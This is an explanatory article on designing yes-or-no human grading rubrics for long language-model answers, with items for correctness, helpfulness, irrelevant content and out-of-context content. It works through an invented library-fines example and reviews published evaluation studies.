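# Yes-or-no rubrics for human grading of long language model answers against a source text

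## The grading task and its four questions

Language models often answer questions from a supplied text, such as a contract, a set of medical guidelines or a few web pages retrieved by a search. To find out how good the answers are, developers usually have people, called raters, read a sample of them. For each answer, the rater receives the source (the text the answer should be based on), the question, and the model's answer, which may run to several paragraphs. The rater then agrees or disagrees with a few fixed statements about the answer, called items. The rubric consists of the items and their definitions, decision rules and examples.

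Researchers call the task of producing such answers long-form question answering. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) defines a long-form question as one that expresses a single need for information and takes several sentences of explanation to answer, typically a "why" or "how" question. Grading these answers is slow, and the subject experts hired to compare pairs of them for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Raters in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) said that paragraph-length answers were hardest to judge when one part was right and the rest repeated or contradicted itself.

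### An invented example

The source, question and answer below are invented, and much shorter than real ones so that every claim stays in view. The source is a public library's lending page:

> Loans last 21 days. You can renew a book online once, unless another reader has reserved it. We charge 20p for each day a book is late, up to a maximum of £5. The town founded the library in 1902.

A reader asks: "How long can I keep a book, and what happens if I am late?" The model's answer makes six claims, a claim being the smallest part of an answer that a source can support or contradict on its own:

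1. You can keep a book for 21 days.
2. You can renew it online once, unless another reader has reserved it.
3. If you are late, you pay 20p a day.
4. The most you can pay is £10.
5. Many British libraries have dropped fines.
6. The town founded the library in 1902.

Claims 1 to 3 match the page. Claim 4 contradicts it, since the cap is £5. The page neither supports nor contradicts claim 5, although the claim is true. BBC's *Islington* and Eichler (2023), which both cover one London council's decision to abolish fines, give different counts of fine-free library services in the UK, but both counts are in the dozens. Claim 6 repeats the page accurately but is irrelevant to the reader's question.

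### Why counting shared words fails

The cheapest way to grade an answer is to have a program, rather than a human rater, measure how many words it shares with a reference answer, which a person has usually written beforehand. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the library's reference answer ends "up to a maximum of £5". If an answer is identical except that it says £10, it is wrong, but its score barely drops. A correct answer that says "three weeks" instead of "21 days" and "never more than five pounds" instead of "up to a maximum of £5" gets a lower score.

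Krishna and colleagues tested ROUGE-L on questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Repeating the question five times, with no answer, scored 20.0, while two published systems that looked up Wikipedia passages before answering scored 18.5 and 16.1. The team's own system scored 24.4, above the 21.2 of the longest human-written answers, yet people who compared the two preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%. The problem persists in Fan, Ling and colleagues' *LFQA-E* (2026), which had automatic methods pick the better of two long answers or declare a tie. ROUGE matched the experts' verdict 52.6% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a separate group of human judges.

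Shared words do carry some information when a question has one closed answer. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) correlated ROUGE-L with human ratings on three datasets. The average correlation was 0.56 on factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, but 0.11 on ambiguous factual questions and slightly below zero on open-ended ones. In two studies, length also changed overlap scores for reasons that had little to do with quality. Krishna and colleagues found that longer outputs raised ROUGE-L, while Xian and colleagues found that overlap measures tended to penalise longer answers. Even an overlap score without these problems could not separate claim 5 from claim 6 in the library answer, because neither would appear in a good reference answer and both would count as surplus words.

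### Three forms of human judgement

A human judgement can take three forms, defined formally in *mR3* (2025), a paper on language models trained to grade other models' answers. In a graded judgement, the grader places one answer on a scale with more than two ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. In a choice between two answers, the grader picks the better one, often with a tie allowed. In a yes-or-no judgement, the grader gives a single answer one of two verdicts, such as whether or not a summary is faithful to its text.

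Each form leaves something out. If a rater gives the library answer 3 out of 5, a developer has to guess why it lost two points. According to *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, a practical guide for developers, people find it easier to choose between two answers than to assign a rating. But the choice is only relative, so one answer wins even if both state the wrong fee. A yes-or-no verdict has a definite meaning on its own but doesn't show degree. The verdict on "Does anything here contradict the source?" is "yes" whether the answer gets one cap wrong or is wrong from start to finish. Experiments that compare yes-or-no marks with graded scales could test how much that loss matters in practice.

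A rater can apply any of the three forms of judgement to the whole answer or to one quality at a time.

### One verdict or several items

Many evaluations ask raters for a single verdict on the whole answer, even when the instructions name several qualities. *GATEAU* (2024), a paper on choosing training examples for models that read long texts, lists correctness, helpfulness, faithfulness and coherence, then asks raters for a win, a tie or a loss. *RAG-QA Arena* (2024), a test of systems that answer from retrieved passages, adds an order of priority. An answer with no untruthful information beats one that has some. If both have some, the one with less wins. If neither has any, the one with more truthful or helpful information wins.

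A rival library answer might give the 21 days, the 20p and the correct £5 cap but leave out renewal. The rival wins under the *RAG-QA Arena* rule because the first answer contains an error. The *GATEAU* instructions leave each rater to decide how to weigh the missing renewal against the wrong cap. The explicit rule is the better design because raters don't have to make that decision. Both methods, though, record only which answer won, so the developer of the losing system cannot tell from the result whether to fix the fee, the remark about other libraries or the founding date.

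Competent people weigh the properties of an answer differently when nobody tells them how much each should count. The experts in Xu and colleagues' study came from seven fields and gave 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers. They often disagreed about which answer was better. Xu and colleagues attribute this to experts valuing properties such as completeness and factual accuracy differently, rather than to poor judgement. Non-experts also weigh these properties differently from experts. In a sample of 50 written justifications from each group, experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times, although the two groups had judged answers to different questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should ask about separate aspects of an answer instead of asking for a single overall score.

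Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which errors a single overall score reflects. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs yes or no for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A regression then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, and so did misrepresenting material in the request, which is the nearest equivalent to contradicting a source. This is probably because raters look for shortcuts, and fluency is quicker to judge than truth. In a second experiment, outputs that sounded more assertive also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though it is hard to say which caused which.

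The same study is also the best evidence that using separate items does not keep raters' judgments fully separate. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an output that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in these outputs, even though neither depends on the prompt. A poor first impression seems to have affected their answers to unrelated items. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, examples and trained raters to reduce the effect, but doubt that anything removes it entirely.

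Four marks from one rater are not independent measurements. They also take longer to collect than one mark, and they don't show which of two systems is better overall. But they record the kinds of fault in an answer, so after grading, someone can decide openly how much each fault matters for a particular use.

### The four qualities

The rubric in question has four items, each about one quality:

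- Correctness: nothing in the answer contradicts the source.
- Helpfulness: the answer gives the asker what the question called for, in a form the asker can use.
- Irrelevant content: the answer contains material that does not help to answer the question, whether or not the source contains it.
- Out-of-context content: the answer contains factual statements that the source neither states, implies nor contradicts, whether or not they are true.

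In practice, an answer can have one of these qualities and lack another, so graders answer a question about each. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems* gives an example. Someone asks what happens under a lease if the tenant misses a payment, and the answer is "Clause 4.2 of the lease agreement addresses missed payments." The source fully supports this answer, but the answer doesn't help the tenant because it doesn't say what happens after a missed payment.

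These four questions are a useful grouping, but no standard prescribes them, and other evaluators use different criteria. *LongQAEval* (2025) had six medical experts judge answers to clinical questions on correctness, relevance and the disclosure of risks, which has no separate question among the four. Jahan and colleagues use nine aspects, including grammar and the use of examples. *GATEAU* combines two of the four questions into one criterion, under which raters deduct points for additional information that is incorrect or unrelated to the question.

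The closest precedent is *WangchanLion and WangchanX MRC Eval* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Nonesung and colleagues, 2024), in which a Thai research group gave five raters four agree-or-disagree questions with nearly the same names as the ones here. The group chose the yes-or-no form to minimize subjective interpretation, and developed the scheme further in *CHIE* (2024). The raters judged three models' answers to 100 questions, and a majority vote decided each mark. SeaLLM V2 was correct on 80 questions, added helpful detail on 80, and included out-of-context information on 45. WangchanLion was correct on 67, added helpful detail on 19, and included out-of-context information on 5. A single score would hide these differences, which could reasonably lead a law firm and a homework helper to prefer different models. F1, a word-overlap measure, ranked WangchanLion first of the three models and SeaLLM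 V2 last.

That result is weak evidence about answers of several paragraphs, because the answers were short, averaging from about 6 to 28 words per model. Two of the definitions also differ from those listed above. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues judged correctness against a reference answer and defined helpfulness as relevant detail beyond the answer itself. A correct reply without such detail therefore failed their helpfulness item, which probably explains much of WangchanLion's 19. The same reply could pass under the definition of helpfulness used here.

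### Marking the library answer

A careful rater might mark the library answer like this:

| Item | Mark | Claims that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the answer contradicts the source | Disagree | 4 |
| The answer gives the asker what the question called for, in a usable form | Agree | 1, 2 and 3 |
| The answer contains irrelevant content | Agree | 6 |
| The answer contains out-of-context content | Agree | 5 |

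"Agree" is good news on helpfulness and bad news on the last two items, which is easy to forget when adding up marks.

The correctness mark is the hardest to dispute. A second rater might overlook the £10 error or want to excuse one error in six claims, but the word "nothing" means that no errors are allowed.

The helpfulness item is the one that two careful raters could answer differently. The reader asked what happens if a book is late, and came away believing that the charge can reach twice its true maximum. A second rater could fairly say that this reader did not get what the question called for, and disagree with the helpfulness item. The first rater could reply that the correctness item has already recorded the error, and that counting it again would make two items measure the same thing. Both have read the answer properly, so only a decision rule in the rubric can settle the disagreement.

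On the irrelevant content question, a second rater might think a single harmless sentence about 1902 is too minor to count. Claim 5 is also debatable, since some raters would consider it useful background for a person worried about fines and others would consider it a distraction. The mark doesn't show that disagreement as long as claim 6 is enough to justify it alone.

A second rater who knows that many libraries have dropped fines might not count claim 5 as out of context, although its truth doesn't matter under the definition. A third might agree with the out-of-context item for the wrong reason, counting the £10 as out of context because that figure appears nowhere on the page. The wording in *CHIE*, which asks whether the answer includes information "not found in the context", would allow that reading. The first and third raters give the same mark when claim 5 is in the answer. If it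 were removed, the third would still agree with the item because of the £10, but the first would not.

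## Defining correctness and out-of-context content

A rubric has to specify what an answer must agree with and what counts as agreeing. Otherwise, two raters who notice the £10 error in the library answer can record it under different items. They can also disagree about whether a true remark about other libraries is a fault.

### Three standards of correctness

An answer can be correct according to the source, a reference answer, or real-world facts. When judging by the source, a rater compares each claim only with the supplied text.

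Under the reference standard, the rater compares the answer with one that somebody has already approved. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, had language models mark answers to factual questions true or false this way, and three graduate students did the same as a check. Raters don't have to read the source, but any mistake in the reference answer carries over into their grades. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) gives an example in which the reference answer to "at what gestational age can you feel a fetus move" was "37 to 41 weeks", which is wrong. Two systems gave the same wrong answer and so matched the reference. Long answers are also harder to grade this way because they can contain many sound statements that no reference answer lists.

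Under the world standard, the rater asks whether each claim is true, whatever the source contains. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) chose this standard to test legal research tools, because lawyers use those tools to find out what the law is. Raters can only check a claim against what they find, so they need a rule for claims they can't confirm. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had three raters use the web to check the answer key for a set of factual questions. The raters marked an answer inaccurate if they found reliable pages that contradicted it, found no support for it, or found that pages disagreed.

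There are six cases, because a source can support a claim, contradict it or not address it, and the claim can be true or false. To illustrate all six with the library example, suppose that the library cut its loans to 14 days yesterday and nobody has updated the page. For the reference column, suppose also that someone wrote a full reference answer from the page.

| Source | World | Example claim | Source standard | Reference standard | World standard |
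|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | True | You pay 20p for each late day | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Supports | False | Loans last 21 days | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| Contradicts | True | Loans last 14 days | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| Contradicts | False | The most you can pay is £10 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Silent | True | Many British libraries have dropped fines | Correct, but out of context | Nothing to compare | Correct |
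| Silent | False | No British library has dropped fines | Correct, but out of context | Nothing to compare | Incorrect |

The source standard suits tasks in which the model had to answer from a given text. Raters need only that text to grade the answer, and the marks measure how well the model used it. Magesh and colleagues themselves suggest that for contract analysis or document summaries, faithfulness to the input would matter more than general facts about the world.

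The drawback is that "correct" has a narrow meaning here. An answer fails on correctness only if it contradicts the page, so the false claim in the last row passes. An answer made up entirely of inventions would also pass if the page contradicted none of them. Readers therefore need to consider the correctness and out-of-context marks together.

Cheng and colleagues use a similar convention in a test of questions about images. A model judge gives one verdict on whether the answer covers the essential facts and another on whether it contradicts the image, common knowledge or a list of facts that people prepared. Extra details can pass if they contradict none of these. Small errors still fail an answer. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it put the artist's signature inside the mural in white. According to the list, the signature was below the mural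 in black.

### The "according to" test

Raters need a test they can apply quickly to decide whether a source supports a claim. The usual one is "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Other researchers had already asked raters whether a summary was faithful to its text, but this team formally defined the yes-or-no judgement and published full instructions for it.

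A claim *s* is attributable to the identified passages *P* if an ordinary hearer, interpreting *s* as of the time it is made, would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. The time matters for claims such as "the library is over 120 years old", which the page supports in some years but not in others.

Raters apply the standard in two steps. They first read the answer without the source and decide whether they can understand it, using the conversation to fill in context. For example, "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". They then see the source and decide whether it fully supports all the information in the answer. The order matters because a rater who has already read the source may mentally fill in what a vague answer leaves out. The verdict does not depend on the answer's relevance or the source's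 quality.

Rashkin and colleagues tried the test on four datasets, with five trained raters for each output. On the support question, pairs of raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was lowest for news summaries, the longest outputs, so raters may also agree less on answers of several paragraphs.

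The raters agreed less with two of the paper's authors, who served as experts on 50 examples from each of two datasets. Alpha was 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for conversational answers. Most disagreements involved vague wording, which the experts tended to judge more strictly. In one case, the answer named John Mayer, but the supporting sentence in the document contained only "mayer". Raters can evidently all interpret the instructions more leniently than the people who wrote them, and high agreement among the raters won't reveal this.

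### Why contradictions and additions need separate items

Under the "according to" test, raters should answer "no" both when an answer adds something the source doesn't support and when it contradicts the source. Rashkin and colleagues include an example of each in their instructions. One answer states that the New York subway opened in "late 1904", but the source gives only the year. Another credits four basketball players with four awards each, but the source gives them three.

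A developer needs to tell these two problems apart. The basketball answer misreports the source text, while the subway answer adds something that isn't in it. Better reading of the source would fix the first problem, and a stricter instruction to stay within the source might fix the second. The first is also easier for readers to check. Anyone who opens the library page can see that £10 is wrong, but checking the remark about other libraries takes research.

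Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tested prompts that make this distinction by telling a model judge to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or needing no support. With one of these prompts, two of three judge models matched human verdicts on whole answers much better than with a prompt asking for a single overall label, but the third did worse. The comparison is a weak test of the labels themselves, because the prompt also made the judges work sentence by sentence.

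Separate items help only if raters record each fault once. If 20 of 100 answers contradict the source without adding anything to it, 10 add something without contradicting it, and 70 do neither, the true rates are 20% for contradictions and 10% for out-of-context content. If raters also count every contradiction as out of context, the second rate rises to 30%. The developer would conclude that outside material is the bigger problem, although contradictions affect twice as many answers. If a new version of the model cut the contradictions to 5, the out-of-context rate would also fall, to 15%, even though the model added outside material just as often.

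If a claim and the source cannot both be true, the claim contradicts the source and counts only against correctness. If they can both be true, the grader checks whether "According to the source" fits in front of the claim. The source supports the claim if the phrase fits, and the claim is out of context if it doesn't. One answer can fail both the correctness and out-of-context items, but only because of different claims.

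The rubric should tell raters what to do by default when they doubt whether a sentence contradicts the source. In one prompt from Jacovi and colleagues' study, a sentence counts as "supported" or "contradictory" only if the text contains "straightforward, indisputable evidence" for that label, and all other sentences count as unsupported. Under that rule, raters would mark a doubtful contradiction under the out-of-context item and use the correctness item only for errors they can prove by pointing to a line in the source.

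### Decision rules for raters

*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent set of rules for deciding whether a statement is supported. The software builds systems that answer from retrieved passages and uses a language model to grade the results. To check those grades, two people judged 383 statements from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A statement counted as supported if the retrieved passages backed it up, even in different words. The raters were told to judge "by the supplied context only, not general truth", and were not allowed to search the web, use AI tools or draw on their own knowledge of the subject. In ambiguous cases, they went by the most literal evidence on the screen.

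In a companion task, graders judged whether the passages supported each statement in a reference answer. A "clear and direct inference" from the passages counted as support. Graders marked a statement "unsupported" if the passages contradicted it or lacked evidence for it, and a compound statement failed if even one important part was unsupported.

On the statements from generated answers, the two raters agreed at least 95% of the time for each document. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was lower, at 0.60 to 0.75. The passages supported nearly every statement, so most judgements were easy and kappa depended on a few hard ones. The result suggests that raters can follow a source-only rule, but they applied it to few unsupported claims.

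The hard cases need rules of their own.

A paraphrase such as "three weeks" for "21 days" is supported, but a changed detail is not, as the "late 1904" example shows. Omissions are less clear. "You can renew once" leaves out the exception for reserved books, and Rashkin and colleagues would fail an answer that lacks important context. With four items available, it seems better to judge a plain omission under the helpfulness item and to record a contradiction only when the wording excludes the exception, as in "you can always renew once". Otherwise, graders would have to record a contradiction for nearly every short answer.

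**Direct inference.** A claim is supported if it follows from the source in one obvious step. If the source says "You can renew a book online once", a rater can accept that a second online renewal is impossible. The claim that the library wants to discourage long loans is out of context because it is a guess about motives. The rubric should also cover names. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, three of five raters refused to call an answer supported when it named Ann Veneman and the document had only "she" and "veneman".

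**Arithmetic.** Raters should accept a calculation if all its inputs are in the source. At 20p a day, a late book reaches the £5 cap after 25 days, so the page supports "after 25 days" and contradicts "after 20 days". A calculation is harder to judge when it needs an outside fact. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films and an answer that gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The addition is right, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical versions.

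**Common knowledge.** The library sum also uses the fact that a pound has 100 pence, which no rater should reject. The same strict prompt from Jacovi and colleagues allows world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". A practical version of this rule lets raters use common knowledge to interpret the source but not to fill its gaps. Raters differ in what they find trivial, so a rubric for medical answers should list the background facts they may assume.

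Raters should judge a claim together with its hedge. "The maximum may be £10" still contradicts a page that fixes the maximum at £5. "Some libraries may waive fines" is hedged, but it is still a factual statement that the page doesn't support. If an answer changes the source's "may charge" to "charges", the stronger claim could be true, but it is out of context because the source doesn't establish it.

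Published instructions conflict on how to grade opinions. Jacovi and colleagues exempt them in their sentence labels, along with greetings, questions and disclaimers, while Rashkin and colleagues fail an answer that calls Louis XIV "a very good person". The out-of-context item covers only factual statements, so a pure opinion should not count as out-of-context, though it may be irrelevant.

**Facts from the question.** If a reader writes that a book is five days late, the answer can repeat this without support from the page. The FACTS Grounding test, described below, also accepts the user's request as support for what an answer says.

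Raters should mark an answer by the source even when they know the source is wrong, and report the error separately. Rashkin and colleagues tell their raters to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, and leave that to another task. This rule can let wrong answers pass. Magesh and colleagues show a legal tool applying a test for abortion laws from a Supreme Court decision that the court had since overruled. If raters had received only the old decision as their source, the answer would have passed. When two retrieved passages disagree, the rubric has to specify which one takes priority, for instance the newer one.

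**Refusals.** "I don't know" makes no claim about the subject, so it neither contradicts the source nor adds to it. Raters can record it only under the helpfulness item. Rehman and colleagues left out questions that were unanswerable from their documents, partly because a refusal gives the grader no factual statements to check. But "The page does not give the late charge" is a claim about the source, and raters should count it as a contradiction because the page does give the charge. They should also count "According to the page, many British libraries have dropped fines" as a contradiction, because it misreports the page even if the libraries have done so.

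### Requiring an answer as well as support

Vague answers would score well on a test of grounding alone. For example, the source fully supports the answer about the lease clause, but that answer doesn't help the tenant.

FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues' test of long answers, combines two yes-or-no verdicts from model judges. The first is whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request. An answer that doesn't is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate. The second is whether the document and the request support every claim that needs support, so a single unsupported claim fails the answer. In the original version, from January 2025, disqualifying ineligible answers lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved the top model to second place. That probably understates how many answers were unhelpful, because the test disqualified an answer only if all three judges agreed it was ineligible.

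Version 2, which Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, keeps the questions and the two verdicts but has new judge models and a revised prompt. Jacovi and colleagues' summary of the first version puts disqualification before the grounding check, while Cheng and colleagues put it last. The order doesn't change the score, since an answer has to pass both. Ruling out non-answers first would save human raters the slow work of checking them against the source.

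The combined score doesn't show why an answer failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the version 2 results, scored 74.2%, and the other quarter of its answers may have contradicted the document, gone beyond it or failed to answer. Separate items would distinguish these failures, and a developer who wanted a pass mark could still compute one from them.

### Correctness and groundedness in legal research tools

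Magesh and colleagues also separated two qualities, but they judged correctness by the world standard. They put more than 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. An answer was correct if its legal information was right, and grounded if it cited authority for its claims and that authority supported them. A tool can state the law accurately but cite a case that doesn't support the statement, and a lawyer who copied that citation into a brief would be in trouble.

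They then combined the codes into one final label. An answer was a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It was incomplete if it didn't address the question or didn't give proper citations for its factual claims. Raters agreed on the final label for 85.4% of answers, with a kappa of 0.77. This is good agreement for difficult legal material, but because it was measured on the combined label, we can't tell from it whether correctness or groundedness was harder to judge.

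Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. A third commercial tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, which its hallucination rate alone would not show. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) dates the tested tools to May 2024, so the rates describe old products. The coding scheme is less dated. It treats a true statement with no citation as a lesser fault than a true statement with a false citation, and graders could not record that difference with a simple "supported or not" question.

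### Should a true addition count as a fault?

Claim 5 in the library answer is true, and some readers would be glad to know it. One reason to mark it anyway is that the reader has the library page but no way to check a statement about other libraries, and so can't tell a true addition from a false one. The rater can't either without doing research, and raters who rely on memory will give different marks because they know different things.

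Every prompt in FACTS Grounding instructs the model to rely only on the supplied document, so an answer that adds outside facts violates that instruction even if the facts are accurate. A company that has approved a set of documents for its customer service may have good reason to want answers based only on those documents.

But additions can also help. A source may use a term without explaining it, or be out of date, as with the 14-day loans. A question may also rest on a mistake that the source doesn't address. Magesh and colleagues describe a tool that failed to correct a user who wrongly believed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. A rule against all additions would discourage the model from correcting such a mistake when the retrieved text lacks the needed fact.

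People also naturally add information that isn't in the source when they write. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, the source article fully supported only 54% of the understandable summaries taken from journalists' own highlights, compared with 87% to 99% of those from three automatic systems. One highlight noted that a football club was bottom of its division, which the article didn't mention. These figures don't show that readers benefit from such additions. Rashkin and colleagues accept that strict attribution can conflict with other aims, and they let users of their standard decide how strict to be.

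Raters can avoid much of the dispute by recording additions without deciding how bad they are. The out-of-context item should apply to every unsupported factual statement, true or false. Whether an addition lowers a system's score should then depend on the system's instructions. If the system was told to use only the source, an addition is a fault. If it was allowed to use other knowledge, someone who is allowed to look things up can check the marked additions and count only the false ones. This check takes far less work than researching every claim, and it catches the false additions that the correctness item misses.

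### Claims 4 and 5 under the rules

The £10 maximum in claim 4 contradicts the £5 on the page, so the claim counts only against correctness. The rater who also marked it as out of context because "£10" appears nowhere on the page counted one error twice. The claim would still be marked incorrect if the library had raised its cap to £10 that morning, but the rater should then report that the page is out of date.

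Claim 5 is consistent with the page, which describes one library's charges. But it would be wrong to write "According to the page, many British libraries have dropped fines," so the claim is out of context. A rater who knows the claim is true should still mark it as out of context. If the claim were "British libraries no longer charge fines," it would contradict the page, since this British library charges 20p a day.

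Under the FACTS Grounding rule, either claim alone would make the answer fail, so it would still fail if the £10 were corrected but claim 5 stayed in. With separate items, the same correction changes the correctness mark from "disagree" to "agree" but does not affect the out-of-context mark.

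## Defining helpfulness and irrelevant content

A rater can justify marking a contradiction or an out-of-context claim by pointing to the source. Helpfulness and irrelevance depend on the question and on what the person asking it wanted, which the rater usually has to guess.

### Why helpfulness is the hardest item

Many people could ask the library question, "How long can I keep a book, and what happens if I am late?" A parent with an overdue picture book needs to know the daily charge. A student who wants a textbook all term cares most about renewal. A journalist comparing libraries might find claim 5, about other libraries dropping fines, the most useful. An answer that helps the parent may not help the student, and the grader cannot tell from the question or the page who is asking.

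Even for one known asker, a helpful answer has to address the question, cover all its parts, be clear enough to follow and leave the asker able to act. A complete answer in legal jargon may be no use to a tenant, but the rater has to give a single yes or no that covers both its completeness and its clarity.

People also want different things from an answer. In *SCRIBE*, Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues (2025) built a small language model that answers students' questions about feedback reports on online courses. They had 108 students talk to this model and two larger ones, then choose a favourite conversation. GPT-4o was the choice of 47% of students, and the rest split evenly between the other two models. About a quarter of the students who chose GPT-4o gave its detailed explanations as the main reason, while 32% of those who chose the small model praised it for being concise. Two raters with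 these different preferences could mark the same long answer differently, and both marks would reflect what some users want.

Helpfulness also overlaps with correctness, because a wrong answer can leave someone worse off than no answer. The instructions for the 2024 test *RAG-QA Arena* define truthful information as information that is correct to answer the query, so anything truthful is also helpful. The library's founding date is accurate, but it would not count as truthful because it doesn't help to answer the question. This definition does little harm when raters only have to pick the better answer. In a rubric that marks helpfulness and correctness separately, it could lead raters to mark an accurate but irrelevant sentence as incorrect.

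### Disagreement about missing information

Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* that careful raters disagree about completeness, even though it seems like the most objective part of helpfulness because a rater can check the answer against the text. The researchers picked eight of 20 crowdworkers after four qualification rounds. The workers judged answers to 589 questions about 78 news articles, with five workers on each answer. Each worker marked the answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all information, listed the sentences in the article that the answer should have used, and explained the decision in writing.

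Agreement was low even when the researchers merged the three "missing" labels, leaving only "complete" and "not complete". Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters, was 0.328. About two-thirds of all marks were "complete", so pairs of raters agreed roughly 70% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. Some raters were also stricter than others. For one model's answers, 69% of one rater's marks were "complete", compared with 43% of another's, although the two may not have judged exactly the same answers.

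Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. An independent expert read 630 of the written explanations and found 87% of them plausible.

The explanations show that raters often noticed the same gap but disagreed about how much it mattered. Five raters judged an answer to "Why is inflation expected to remain elevated?" Four said it was missing major information and one said minor, but all five listed the same sentence about housing demand and quotas among the omissions. For "How long did it take to end?", one rater listed six missing sentences and called the gap minor. Another listed three, two of which were also on the first rater's list, and called the gap major. A third listed three sentences that neither of the others had mentioned, so raters also disagreed about which information was relevant.

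In one pair of explanations, a rater recorded an error under the wrong heading. An answer about a Thai election said that foreign powers had voiced some concerns that actually came from a Thai candidate. One rater called the answer correct and complete. Another noticed the mistake but marked the answer as missing minor information, even though the form had a separate question about correctness.

Wadhwa and colleagues then had GPT-4 convert each label and explanation into a score out of 100, using a rubric that deducted 5 to 30 points for minor gaps and at least 40 for major ones. The average rank correlation between raters barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32. Three experts who applied the same rubric to a sample of the explanations ranked the minor gaps fairly consistently, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.62, but the major ones much less so, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.25. Explanations make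 disagreements easier to understand without removing them. A yes-or-no item that asks whether an answer is missing anything "important" would cause similar disagreement, so the rubric should specify what the asker needs as fully as possible beforehand.

### Three ways to define helpfulness

The simplest option is one overall item that names the asker and the purpose. For the library, it could read, "A member who has a book at home, and who will not open the page, could use this answer to return the book on time or work out the charge." This wording excludes the journalist and makes renewal less important than the charge. Raters can also apply it to faults nobody predicted, such as an answer that buries the charge in the fourth paragraph. But they still have to weigh completeness against clarity, and a "no" doesn't show which was lacking. Naming an asker should make raters more consistent,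 though this is a reasonable guess and not a measured effect.

A rubric can also split helpfulness into narrower items, such as whether the answer addresses the question, covers each part of it, and can be acted on. Fawzi and colleagues wrote rules for two such items. Their relevance item passes any answer that meaningfully responds to the question, even without much detail, and fails one that is vague, is unrelated, or misses the core of the question. Their actionability item requires clear steps, but answers to purely informational questions pass automatically because the student has nothing to do. That exemption is worth copying, since raters would otherwise have to invent an action for a question like "When was the library founded?"

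Two researchers applied these rules to 60 responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 for relevance and 1.00 for actionability, much higher than the agreement on completeness in the news study. The comparison favors the narrow items, because the two researchers had themselves agreed on the rules and the sample was small. Still, it suggests that people can apply a narrow item consistently once someone has decided how to handle the difficult cases.

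Narrow items can still miss something that users care about. The 108 students also rated each model from 1 to 5 on relevance, usefulness, actionability, coverage and conciseness, and the models did not differ significantly on any of these. Yet nearly half the students preferred GPT-4o. A forced choice may reveal differences too small to show up in ratings, or the five criteria may have left out part of what made a conversation good.

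The most specific option is to write a list of required points for each question. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AuthTrace*, did this for 2,099 questions about the essays of five Chinese writers. One question asks how Lu Xun defended himself when a critic raised the subject of congratulatory telegrams to Maxim Gorky, and which writer he did congratulate. A full answer has to make three points:

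- Lu Xun admitted that he had read little of Gorky's work.
- He sent Gorky no telegram, because nobody had asked him to and he hadn't thought of it.
- He did send one to Alexander Serafimovich, because he had proofread the Chinese translation of Serafimovich's novel.

Whoever writes such a list decides once what matters, so raters no longer have to. For the library question, the required points could be the 21 days, the 20p a day and the maximum charge, with renewal optional. Somebody else might require renewal too, since it affects how long a reader can keep a book. Raters who use the same list will still apply the same decision, and anyone who disagrees with it can see it and object.

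Lists of required points take a lot of work to write and can contain mistakes. Wu and colleagues had a language model write theirs, and a human check of 200 questions found 97% valid. In most of the invalid cases, the quoted evidence did not support every required point. A fixed list can also fail good answers. A student who asks "How can I improve my performance?" could get several good answers with no points in common, and the list would fail all but one of them. A list also does not cover whether the asker can understand the answer.

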